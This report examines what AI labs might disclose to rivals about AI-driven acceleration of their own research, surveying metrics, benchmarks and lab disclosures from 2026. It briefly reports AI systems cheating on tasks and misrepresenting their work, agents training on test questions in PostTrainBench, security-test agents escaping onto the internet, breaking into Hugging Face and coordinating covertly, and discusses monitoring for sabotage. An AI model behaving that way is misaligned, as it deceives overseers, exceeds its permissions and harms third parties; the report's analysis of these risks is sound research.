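# What AI labs should be obliged to tell competitors about automated AI research

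## What is automated AI research, and who might be told about it?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. It happens mostly inside labs, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. In the most extreme case, called recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems would design and build their own successors without human direction. No lab has reported reaching that point, but AI already writes most of the code at the leading labs, and many people who work there expect the pace of research to rise sharply. The labs compete with one another, and each keeps most of what it knows about its own pace private. Whether a lab should have to tell its competitors about a speed-up depends first on what information it could give them.

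### The steps of the work, and which of them AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (June 2026), divides building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the computing infrastructure and oversee training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. Work typically starts with a question, such as whether a different mix of training data would make the model better at mathematics. Someone then designs and codes an experiment, usually on a small model, runs it, and judges whether the result is real and would hold at full size. Improvements that pass this check go into the next large training run.

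AI is strongest in the middle of that sequence, at coding and running experiments. For example, Anthropic reports that a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of its training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's model, access to the computing cluster and a little text for context. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates the work would normally take two to three days.

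People still do most of the work of choosing the question and judging the answer, though their role is less secure than it was a year ago. In April 2026 Anthropic gave agents built on Claude an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment and closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

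Anthropic also took 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked various models to suggest the next step. A separate model, which could see how each session ended, rated the newest model's suggestion above the human's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Improving on researchers' mistakes is still some way short of running a research programme. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) add in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that today's systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their own work, so people still have to step in.

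### Share, uplift and acceleration

Discussions of automated research often conflate three quantities. AI's share of the work is the proportion that AI does, measured in lines of code or research tasks, for instance. Uplift is how much more a researcher produces with AI help than without it. Acceleration is how much faster AI capabilities as a whole improve because of AI help. AI could write nine-tenths of a lab's code while uplift stayed small, if engineers spent the hours they saved on checking that code. Uplift could also be large while acceleration stayed small, if researchers had to wait for the same chips.

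Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, explains much of the slippage. When one part of a process gets faster, the other parts limit how much the whole speeds up. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Suppose coding takes up 60 days of a 100-day research project and becomes 8 times faster. The coding now takes 7.5 days, but the other work still takes 40, so the project takes 47.5 days and is about 2.1 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would be only 2.5 times faster. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck once AI began producing more code.

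The formula assumes a fixed mix of tasks, but in practice the mix shifts. When code becomes easier to produce, people write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined what Anthropic's report of an eightfold rise in code per engineer implies for research output. In a strict case included in the discussion of his analysis, coding and other work each take half of an engineer's time, and progress needs both in fixed proportion. An engineer who spent time sensibly would then never produce more than twice as much code, so most of an eightfold rise would be surplus. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his modelling. The assumption of fixed proportions is also severe, since researchers can often replace careful thought with a larger number of quick experiments.

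Estimating how much uplift in staff productivity accelerates AI progress requires a further assumption, and informed people make very different ones. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress through staff productivity would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. It argues that if uplift means researchers working faster, Anthropic's estimate implies speeding up their labour about fortyfold, and it guesses that fivefold would be enough. Because these estimates differ so much, a lab could report its uplift exactly and still leave readers unsure whether its progress was accelerating dramatically.

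Acceleration can also have other causes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks progress over years with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and finds that the index's growth rate rose by 90% in April 2024. That roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which labs train to work through a problem in steps. At the time, AI was still writing only a few per cent of the code at Anthropic.

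### Why a speed-up might matter to others

A faster lab would concern the rest of the world most if the speed-up reinforced itself. Better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, which then builds better systems. But discoveries tend to get harder as the easy ones run out. Chan and colleagues express the balance between these two effects as one number, r, the returns to research effort. If r is below 1, progress slows even after AI has taken over all the research. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same pace, and if r is above 1, it keeps getting faster.

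Their model makes the growth rate of software quality, A, proportional to A^(λ − β), where λ measures the returns to extra research labour, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and r is λ/β. Averaging earlier estimates from three fields of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

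Even well short of that, outsiders would have less time to prepare defences. Chan and colleagues point out that AI can speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to patients one at a time. Human oversight would also weaken, as researchers stepped back from the work and lost the practice that lets them spot faults. An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 shows what agents may do when nobody is watching closely. Agents it had assigned to security tests had got onto the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had coordinated over a makeshift message board.

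One company might also pull far ahead of everyone else. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) worry about a widening gap between the models the public can use and those in internal deployment, meaning used inside the lab that made them, often before or without release. Such a gap could give the lab economic power or an advantage in cyber operations, and outsiders might not notice it forming.

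Sceptics doubt that the gains will go that far. Nathan Lambert, as summarised in *Monday AI Radar 18*, expects "lossy self-improvement", in which models become central to building models, but the more agents and computing power a lab adds, the more effort is wasted or repeated. Compute may be the tightest limit. The limited data available suggest that software alone cannot drive an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the training runs they inform, but nobody has established whether they must. Large training runs can also take three months or more, regardless of how capable their designers are.

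The estimates of r are also uncertain. In two of the three fields, the 90% interval extends well below 1. All the estimates come from years in which labs were adding chips quickly, which may make software's contribution look larger than it was. Fist and colleagues found that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up, although Anthropic's own benchmarking did.

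So the case for alarm is unproven, and the labs hold most of the evidence that would test it. Sceptics have as much reason as anyone to want that evidence. Chan and colleagues write that, to estimate r properly, researchers need to know how companies divide their spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for AI systems that do research.

### Who might be told, and what

A lab could disclose its progress to four kinds of recipient. Rival labs could respond directly by slowing down, speeding up or copying the work. A government body could act on behalf of everyone else and, if the law allowed it, compel answers. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates frontier models. An intermediary could receive confidential data from several labs and pass on only what those labs had agreed to share.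 This could be an auditor or an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, through which leading labs share some safety information. Finally, the lab could tell the public by publishing the information.

Recent disclosure proposals mostly leave out competitors. Chan and colleagues would send standardised reports to governments and third-party auditors. Fist and colleagues want labs and industry bodies to share information about trends publicly. In September 2026 Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* for the public, third parties and governments. Competitors can read whatever a lab publishes, so a separate duty to tell them matters only for facts too sensitive to make public, which are also the facts a lab has most reason to guard.

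Much depends on whether a fact shows how fast a lab is moving or how it does so. A competitor who hears "Our models are improving twice as fast as last year" learns that something is working, but not what it is, which a description of the training method would reveal. Anthropic drew roughly this line in the autumn of 2026, when it let METR examine its research for 11 weeks. METR could publish its main conclusion, which *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports as an estimate that Anthropic was progressing on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

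METR found it hard even to describe some of the redactions without revealing what they covered, and this problem is likely to recur. To show that AI help, rather than extra chips, caused a speed-up, a lab may have to reveal how it uses its chips, which is part of its method. It could safely share a figure for speed alone, but others would find that hard to check.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories that day. The copy has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employees accounted for 533 of the total, OpenAI employees for 330, Google employees for 191 and Meta employees for 62. By early August there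 were more than 1,300 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, noted that xAI was absent and passed on a rough count that nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, but only 2% of Google DeepMind's.

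The signatories warned that labs might be close to automating AI research and that AI capabilities could then advance faster than humans can understand and control them. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask anyone to slow down now. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who thought this disingenuous because the people in charge of the labs "could just stop". The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves.

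Fist and colleagues observe that the short text contains no specific justification for its claims and that "pacing" could cover many different policies. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks advanced AI could well destroy civilisation, complained that the signatories had played down the danger. The signatories did not name a trigger, meaning a measured event or threshold that would bring a duty into force, or say who would do the measuring. They also wrote nothing about what labs should tell one another.

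The signatories' argument assumes that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that experts explained the appeal to Washington in the same way: a lab that held back by itself would lose ground to less cautious rivals, so the labs wanted someone to verify that all were following the same rules. Anthropic had written in June that it expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. A lab cannot act on such a promise without knowing how fast its competitors are going, and Anthropic itself observed that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

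Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, one of the signatories, called for more openness about frontier training, internal deployment and the pace of progress, so that the public and policymakers could make the decisions. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, warned when he signed that coordinating a slowdown would raise antitrust problems.

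## Which measurements show that AI is speeding up AI research?

"Pacing the Frontier" does not specify which measurements would show that AI is speeding up AI research. Researchers have proposed many. Some test how well models perform research tasks. Others track how much more people produce with AI help, how labs spend their money and time, or how fast the resulting models improve. All of them can mislead, and outsiders can see few of the ones that come closest to measuring acceleration.

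### Tests of research ability

The best-known result of this kind is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and usually sets a task's length to the geometric mean time of their successful attempts. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, with the chance of success on a task of length t given by 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). Here h is the 50% time horizon, since the formula equals one half when t = h, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

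A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and agents usually finish them much sooner. It does not mean that the model has an even chance at every such task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the best models had a time horizon of around 50 minutes, a figure that had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. That looks like acceleration, but the individual estimates have become very imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports estimates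 of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the second estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which could mean almost no progress from 5 hours or a thirteenfold increase.

The interval was so wide because the test was close to saturation, the point at which models solve nearly every task. When a model solves almost everything, there is little evidence of the task length at which its success rate falls to one half. METR also had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had only a rough guess of how long a person would need. In May 2026 METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. A sudden speed-up would therefore be hardest to see in the newest models, where it should appear first.

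METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Adding longer tasks does not fix the time-horizon scale itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold rises. If models improved steadily, their measured horizon would rise quickly to about 30 minutes and more slowly after that.

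The trend is still better evidence than any single time horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, but this possible bias remains untested.

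The tasks in METR's main suite also leave out parts of research. They come with clear instructions, and a computer can score the result. Researchers often have to work out what the question is, using context built up over months, and may wait weeks to learn whether they were right. Labs train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where success is easy to check. Models have therefore improved most on the kind of task that is also easiest to put in a benchmark. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

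In one of its November tests of this kind of judgement, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures for real work inside two labs. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied, which suggests that they overstate the trend as well as the length of the horizons.

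PostTrainBench tests something closer to a lab's daily work. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents small "base" models, which can predict text but have not learned to follow instructions. An agent had ten hours and one high-end chip to train a model to score as high as possible on a chosen benchmark. In results from March 2026, the best agent's models averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions trained by the models' makers. But on one narrow test of using software tools, a small Google model scored 89% after an agent trained it, while Google's own version scored 67%.

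Those scores are several model generations old, so today's agents would probably do much better. But beating a developer on one benchmark is easier than matching it on everything a product has to do. Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions or submitting a model someone else had trained. Anyone who uses such a score as a sign of research ability has to check how the agent got it.

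Few tests measure the work that people still mostly do. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) arrange research tasks as a ladder, from engineering through running experiments to having ideas and, at the top, setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. METR's evaluation-design task begins to fill that gap, but scoring it takes expert time, and experts may disagree about what counts as useful.

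### Uplift: surveys and trials

One way to find out whether AI helps researchers is to ask them. Surveys are cheap, and a lab can survey the people whose productivity matters most. The answers can also be striking. By late 2026, for example, Anthropic staff were informally reporting that AI made them about 12 times as productive.

Answers to staff surveys are hard to interpret. Anthropic used a staff survey in the section on automated research in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed that section and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, Anthropic's framing of the survey and the coarseness of the questions. It also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

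*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR in which 16 developers worked on large software projects they already knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI could be used on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but it made them 19% slower. Even after finishing, they believed it had made them 20% faster.

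That result is out of date as a measurement of AI. The tools date from early 2025, and the developers knew their code so well that an assistant had little to add. Their misjudgement of the effect matters more today, because they were skilled and had just done the work, but still got the direction of the effect wrong. That doesn't prove that lab staff now overestimate how much AI speeds them up, but their confidence is only weak evidence of a speedup.

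In February, METR (2026) published further uplift data that pointed towards a speed-up. METR doubted the size of the effect because some developers no longer wanted to take part if they had to do half of their tasks without AI, and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR has since looked at alternatives, such as automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. Randomised trials may get harder to run as labs come to depend on AI, because they will not want to switch it off for half of their work.

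*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests a broader design that compares people alone, AI alone and the two together. If AI alone does best, the task is a candidate for full automation. If the mixed team does best, people still add something, though what they add depends on how the team divides the work. These trials are expensive, and trials run at different times may not be comparable because participants vary in skill. Even a perfect trial would measure uplift only on the chosen tasks.

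### Money, time and incidents inside the lab

A lab's organisation should change as it hands its research over to AI. In March 2026 Chan, Padarath and colleagues listed 14 metrics, several of which would reflect such changes. One is the capital share of research spending, meaning computing costs as a percentage of everything the lab spends on AI research and development. A lab that spent $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff would have a capital share of 80%. If it ran AI agents instead of hiring more people, the share would rise.

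The share would also rise if the lab bought chips for one very large training run, and it would fall if competition for talent drove up salaries. Distinguishing these causes from automation would require knowing how the lab uses its computing power. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect automation to shift computing towards internal inference, which means running finished models inside the lab. If they are right, the share and the fraction of computing used for internal inference would both rise as agents did more of the research.

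Labs could also use software to log how many hours researchers spend on coding, planning experiments and checking AI's output. If coding hours fell while checking hours rose, that would show that AI had taken over some of the coding, but not whether research had become faster. Labs would also have to address the privacy of the staff they monitored.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues also propose counting AI subversion incidents, in which AI systems try to undermine real research, for example by sabotaging experiments or hiding misbehaviour. The count measures how much oversight the work needs, so it is more useful for judging the danger of a speed-up than its size. A rise may mean that agents behave worse, that there are more agents, or that the lab has got better at detecting incidents. A count of zero may mean that the lab did not look for them.

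A second metric on the list, the share of staged sabotage attempts that a lab's monitoring catches, helps estimate how many real incidents the lab misses. The lab can measure it by instructing an AI system to attempt sabotage in a realistic test environment. If monitoring catches half of the staged attempts and the lab finds ten incidents in its real work, the true number is probably closer to twenty, provided real attempts are about as easy to spot as staged ones.

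Little data existed for these metrics when the paper appeared. For most of them, someone still had to write the survey, define what counts as an incident or add up the spending. Chan, Padarath and colleagues want governments to build systems for confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals. They consider four metrics promising for this: capital share, the use of computing power, subversion incidents and the role of AI in high-stakes decisions. Industry-wide totals would protect each lab's secrets, but they would also hide whether one lab had pulled ahead of the rest.

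Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) takes a more detailed approach, modelled on the database that economists use to break American jobs down into tasks. Because that database describes the work of computer researchers too vaguely to be of much use here, Epoch AI drew up its own list of more than sixty tasks in six categories. The category for running experiments, for instance, includes watching training runs and catching problems as they emerge. Each task gets a rating from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large chunks under close direction, and at 4 it leads while a person supervises.

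Epoch AI's first ratings, from June 2026, are its own judgements, which it describes as quite subjective. A lab could do better by rating the same tasks from its usage logs. But a rising average would still be ambiguous, because nobody knows which tasks AI must master before progress speeds up sharply. Future systems might also skip steps that people need. For example, AI agents that share results directly don't need a memo summarising them, so a low score for memo-writing would not matter.

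### How fast the models improve

The most direct sign of acceleration is that models get better faster. A single benchmark can't track this over many years, because weak models all score close to 0% and strong ones close to 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes how Epoch AI's capability index avoids this problem. A statistical model gives every AI model a capability score and every benchmark a difficulty score, using the values that best fit all the known results. Because many models have results on both older and newer benchmarks, the index can still compare new models after the best ones score close to 100% on the older benchmarks. The slope of the best models' capability scores over time measures the pace of progress.

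Epoch AI cautions that the 2024 bend in its index may not reflect a general speed-up, because the benchmarks lean towards programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Fist and colleagues found no second bend as of August 2026, so the public index did not show the effect many people at the labs were describing.

Including unreleased models changes the estimate. METR's assessment of Anthropic used the lab's internal version of the index, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the resulting estimate at about 1.9 times the earlier pace. The range for METR's overall conclusion is about 1.3 to 3. Mowshowitz grants that, based on released models alone, one could argue that there was a single step up with Claude Mythos and that progress was otherwise unchanged.

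The choice of baseline and the method of dating models can both change such an estimate considerably. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the baseline as the twelve months before October 2025, while Mowshowitz describes one that starts in March 2024. If a lab could choose the period after seeing the data, it could make the same record look more or less dramatic. An index that dated older models by their public release and newer ones by their first internal use would bend upwards even if the underlying trend had not changed.

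A steeper slope also doesn't show what caused it. METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the reasons. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

One can, however, work backwards from the slope to estimate how much uplift would produce it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, treats overall progress as a combination of better software and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate while the pace of overall progress doubles, software has to make up the whole difference. It must improve three times as fast as before if it used to supply half of the progress, and two and a half times as fast if it supplied two-thirds. Cotra widens this range to between two and three times,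 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it AI caused.

Better software requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the pace of software progress rises with the square root of each. With the same chips, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra puts the uplift at roughly ten times.

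That is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic staff reported. The agreement is some evidence for both figures, since one is calculated from the models and the other comes from the people who build them. But every step of the calculation rests on an assumption, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain. The two figures may also define uplift differently. Cotra's tenfold uplift means that each researcher does ten days of work in one, which is worth much more than having nine extra colleagues, but staff who answer a survey may have either in mind.

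Algorithmic efficiency, a narrower measure of outcomes, tracks how much less computing power a lab needs each year to reach the same performance. If a model that took 100 units of compute last year takes 50 this year, efficiency has doubled. Ho and colleagues estimated gains of about sixfold a year. The measure holds performance fixed, which excludes gains from buying more chips and makes it a better guide to research progress than the index.

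Outsiders can only estimate how quickly the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance is falling, because labs seldom publish how much they used to train a model. The estimate also depends on the benchmark, since a lab might halve the computing power needed to reach a certain score in mathematics and save much less on everything else. Inside a lab, researchers can make cleaner comparisons by training models of different designs to the same loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Even then, faster gains would be evidence of better research, and researchers would still need to show that AI caused them.

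### Why the evidence leaves both sides unmoved

At the CSET workshop, people with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress towards AI far beyond human ability or slower progress that would level off earlier. Toner and colleagues found that each group could readily explain evidence that seemed to favour the other's view.

At the time, for example, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited general intelligence. People who expected fast progress blamed the software that connected models to the screen, and thought the weakness would disappear once that software improved. The two groups also disagreed about what it meant that AI could do a growing share of research tasks. Those who expected fast progress thought AI would soon do the remaining tasks too. Those who expected slow progress thought AI was working through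 the tasks that were easiest to define and check, and would therefore reach the hard ones sooner.

This reflects different ideas of how research works. AI might multiply researchers' productivity until progress explodes, or the same productivity gain might fade because each new discovery takes more effort. Progress might be limited by the slowest human task, as Amdahl's law suggests. Or people might keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so that research speeds up a great deal but still needs people. All four can look alike in the early stages, when AI's share of the work is rising and no limit has yet slowed progress.

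The disagreement was still unresolved in November 2026. Within about two weeks of each other, Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation led to superintelligence within a year, and Naam wrote that data from inside the labs looked nothing like such forecasts. Cotra relied on the slope of an index and Naam on the length of tasks that labs actually hand over to AI, so both could be right about their own figures.

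Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's assessment moved many forecasters towards earlier dates. But METR had seen the internal data and most of its readers had not, so a sceptic could reasonably want to see the redacted part before being persuaded.

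Toner and colleagues suggest two indicators that should separate the competing views better than others. The first is whether researchers keep moving on to new tasks as AI takes over their old ones, which would favour the view that people stay central. The second is how long AI takes to move from each rung of the research ladder to the next. If these times shrink, full automation may be close, though data about the highest rungs may arrive only shortly before it happens.

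### Which signs come early, and who can see them

A leading indicator changes before research speeds up, and a lagging one changes afterwards. Tests of ability are leading indicators, because a model has to be able to do a task before a lab can rely on it for that task. Toner and colleagues class signs from inside companies as lagging, and the delay can be long. They note that if AI took over research quickly, labs might sideline their human researchers before any change appeared in hiring.

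| Indicator | Timing | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons, PostTrainBench and similar tests | Leading | Anyone, for released models; the lab alone, for unreleased ones |
| Staff surveys | Lagging | The lab |
| Controlled trials | Lagging, and slow to run | Outsiders, for public tools; the lab, for its own staff and models |
| Ratings of AI's role in each research task | Lagging | Outsiders roughly; the lab in detail |
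| Capital share of research spending | Lagging | The lab |
| Use of computing power; number of researchers | Lagging | Outsiders roughly; the lab exactly |
| Researchers' time; AI subversion incidents | Lagging | The lab |
| Capability index | Lagging | Anyone, for released models; the lab alone, for unreleased ones |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Lagging | Outsiders roughly; the lab exactly |

The leading indicators that outsiders can see are the ones that saturate and rely on tidy tasks. A rival has to wait for evidence that research has actually sped up until the lab releases the resulting models, while the lab can score them as soon as it has trained them. Toner and colleagues point out that a lab may keep its best model to itself for longer as automated research becomes more important to its competitive position. Public scores would then fall further behind the lab's own as the speed-up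 grew.

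## What have the labs disclosed about their own speed-up?

Outsiders can see few of these indicators themselves, so they depend largely on what labs choose to publish. Three labs published figures about their own automated research in 2026: Anthropic in June, OpenAI in September and Google DeepMind in October. Anthropic and OpenAI thought AI was speeding up their research, while Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its progress. The labs measured different things, so they may disagree less than these findings suggest.

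### Anthropic: code, staff estimates and tests of judgement

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that staff accepted into the company's shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. The company's leaders have publicly said 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic thinks 80% is somewhat low because its tracking misses some of what Claude writes, and the code not attributed to Claude includes files that no person typed.

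The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for four years. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when agents started working alone for longer. Given this timing, Claude probably caused most of the rise. But Anthropic warns that eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of their quality. According to a note by METR, the same figure makes an uplift of more than twofold plausible.

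Some of the extra code was also for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic benefited from the fixes, but it did not gain four years of progress, because it would never have assigned someone to the job for that long.

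Anthropic tried to exclude this kind of work from its staff survey. In March 2026 it asked 130 people from across its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, than they would have without AI. It asked them to consider only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. It still finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster. The median doesn't show whether the people whose work limits the lab's progress gained as much as everyone else.

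Anthropic also measured how often Claude succeeded in real coding sessions. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, its success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, counting one as a success only if Claude clearly finished the job without needing correction. Anthropic notes that the rate can fluctuate when the mix of work changes. Engineers who have come to trust Claude may also give it different tasks or check its answers less closely.

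Anthropic makes a more controlled comparison by repeating the same test with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

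The test does not show that Anthropic now trains its models 52 times faster. Anthropic explains in a footnote that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and that only comparisons between models, or between a model and a person, are informative. The task also has a fixed goal and an automatic score, and models have improved most at this kind of work.

Only the next-step test, in which models suggest what a researcher should do next, deals directly with judgement. When a researcher had taken a wrong turn, Mythos Preview succeeded 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. When researchers had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Claude's overall performance therefore depends on how often researchers go wrong. If both rates held generally, researchers would have to take a wrong turn in more than two-thirds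 of these decisions for Claude to make the better choice more than half the time. That seems unlikely at a leading lab, so the improvement since November is better evidence than the 64% rate.

In September Anthropic followed the June essay with a direct estimate that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work, released alongside three measurements of the pace of development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction, but people still supervise it.

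According to Mowshowitz, the forecaster Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research could be close to fully automated by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining tasks will be automated as quickly as the first quarter of them were, although a lab would normally hand over the easiest tasks first. Anthropic has not said how close it is to models that improve themselves without people.

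### OpenAI: what the agents do all day

In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared that it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by that month. It defines the intern as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so another lab could apply it more strictly or more loosely. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

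Fortune (2026) called the post an unusually detailed picture of how far automation had gone inside a leading lab. Most of the detail concerns how much researchers use coding agents. By mid-August, the research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI counts a workday as eight hours, so this comes to roughly 25 hours of agent running time per person per day, or about one agent working around the clock for each member of staff. Until June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The total counts hours that agents spend on failed approaches the same as hours spent on successful ones.

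Spending indicates how unevenly people use the agents. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000 worth. OpenAI calculated these figures at the prices outside customers pay, so its own costs were probably lower. It also counted everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so the median might well be higher among those who design and run experiments.

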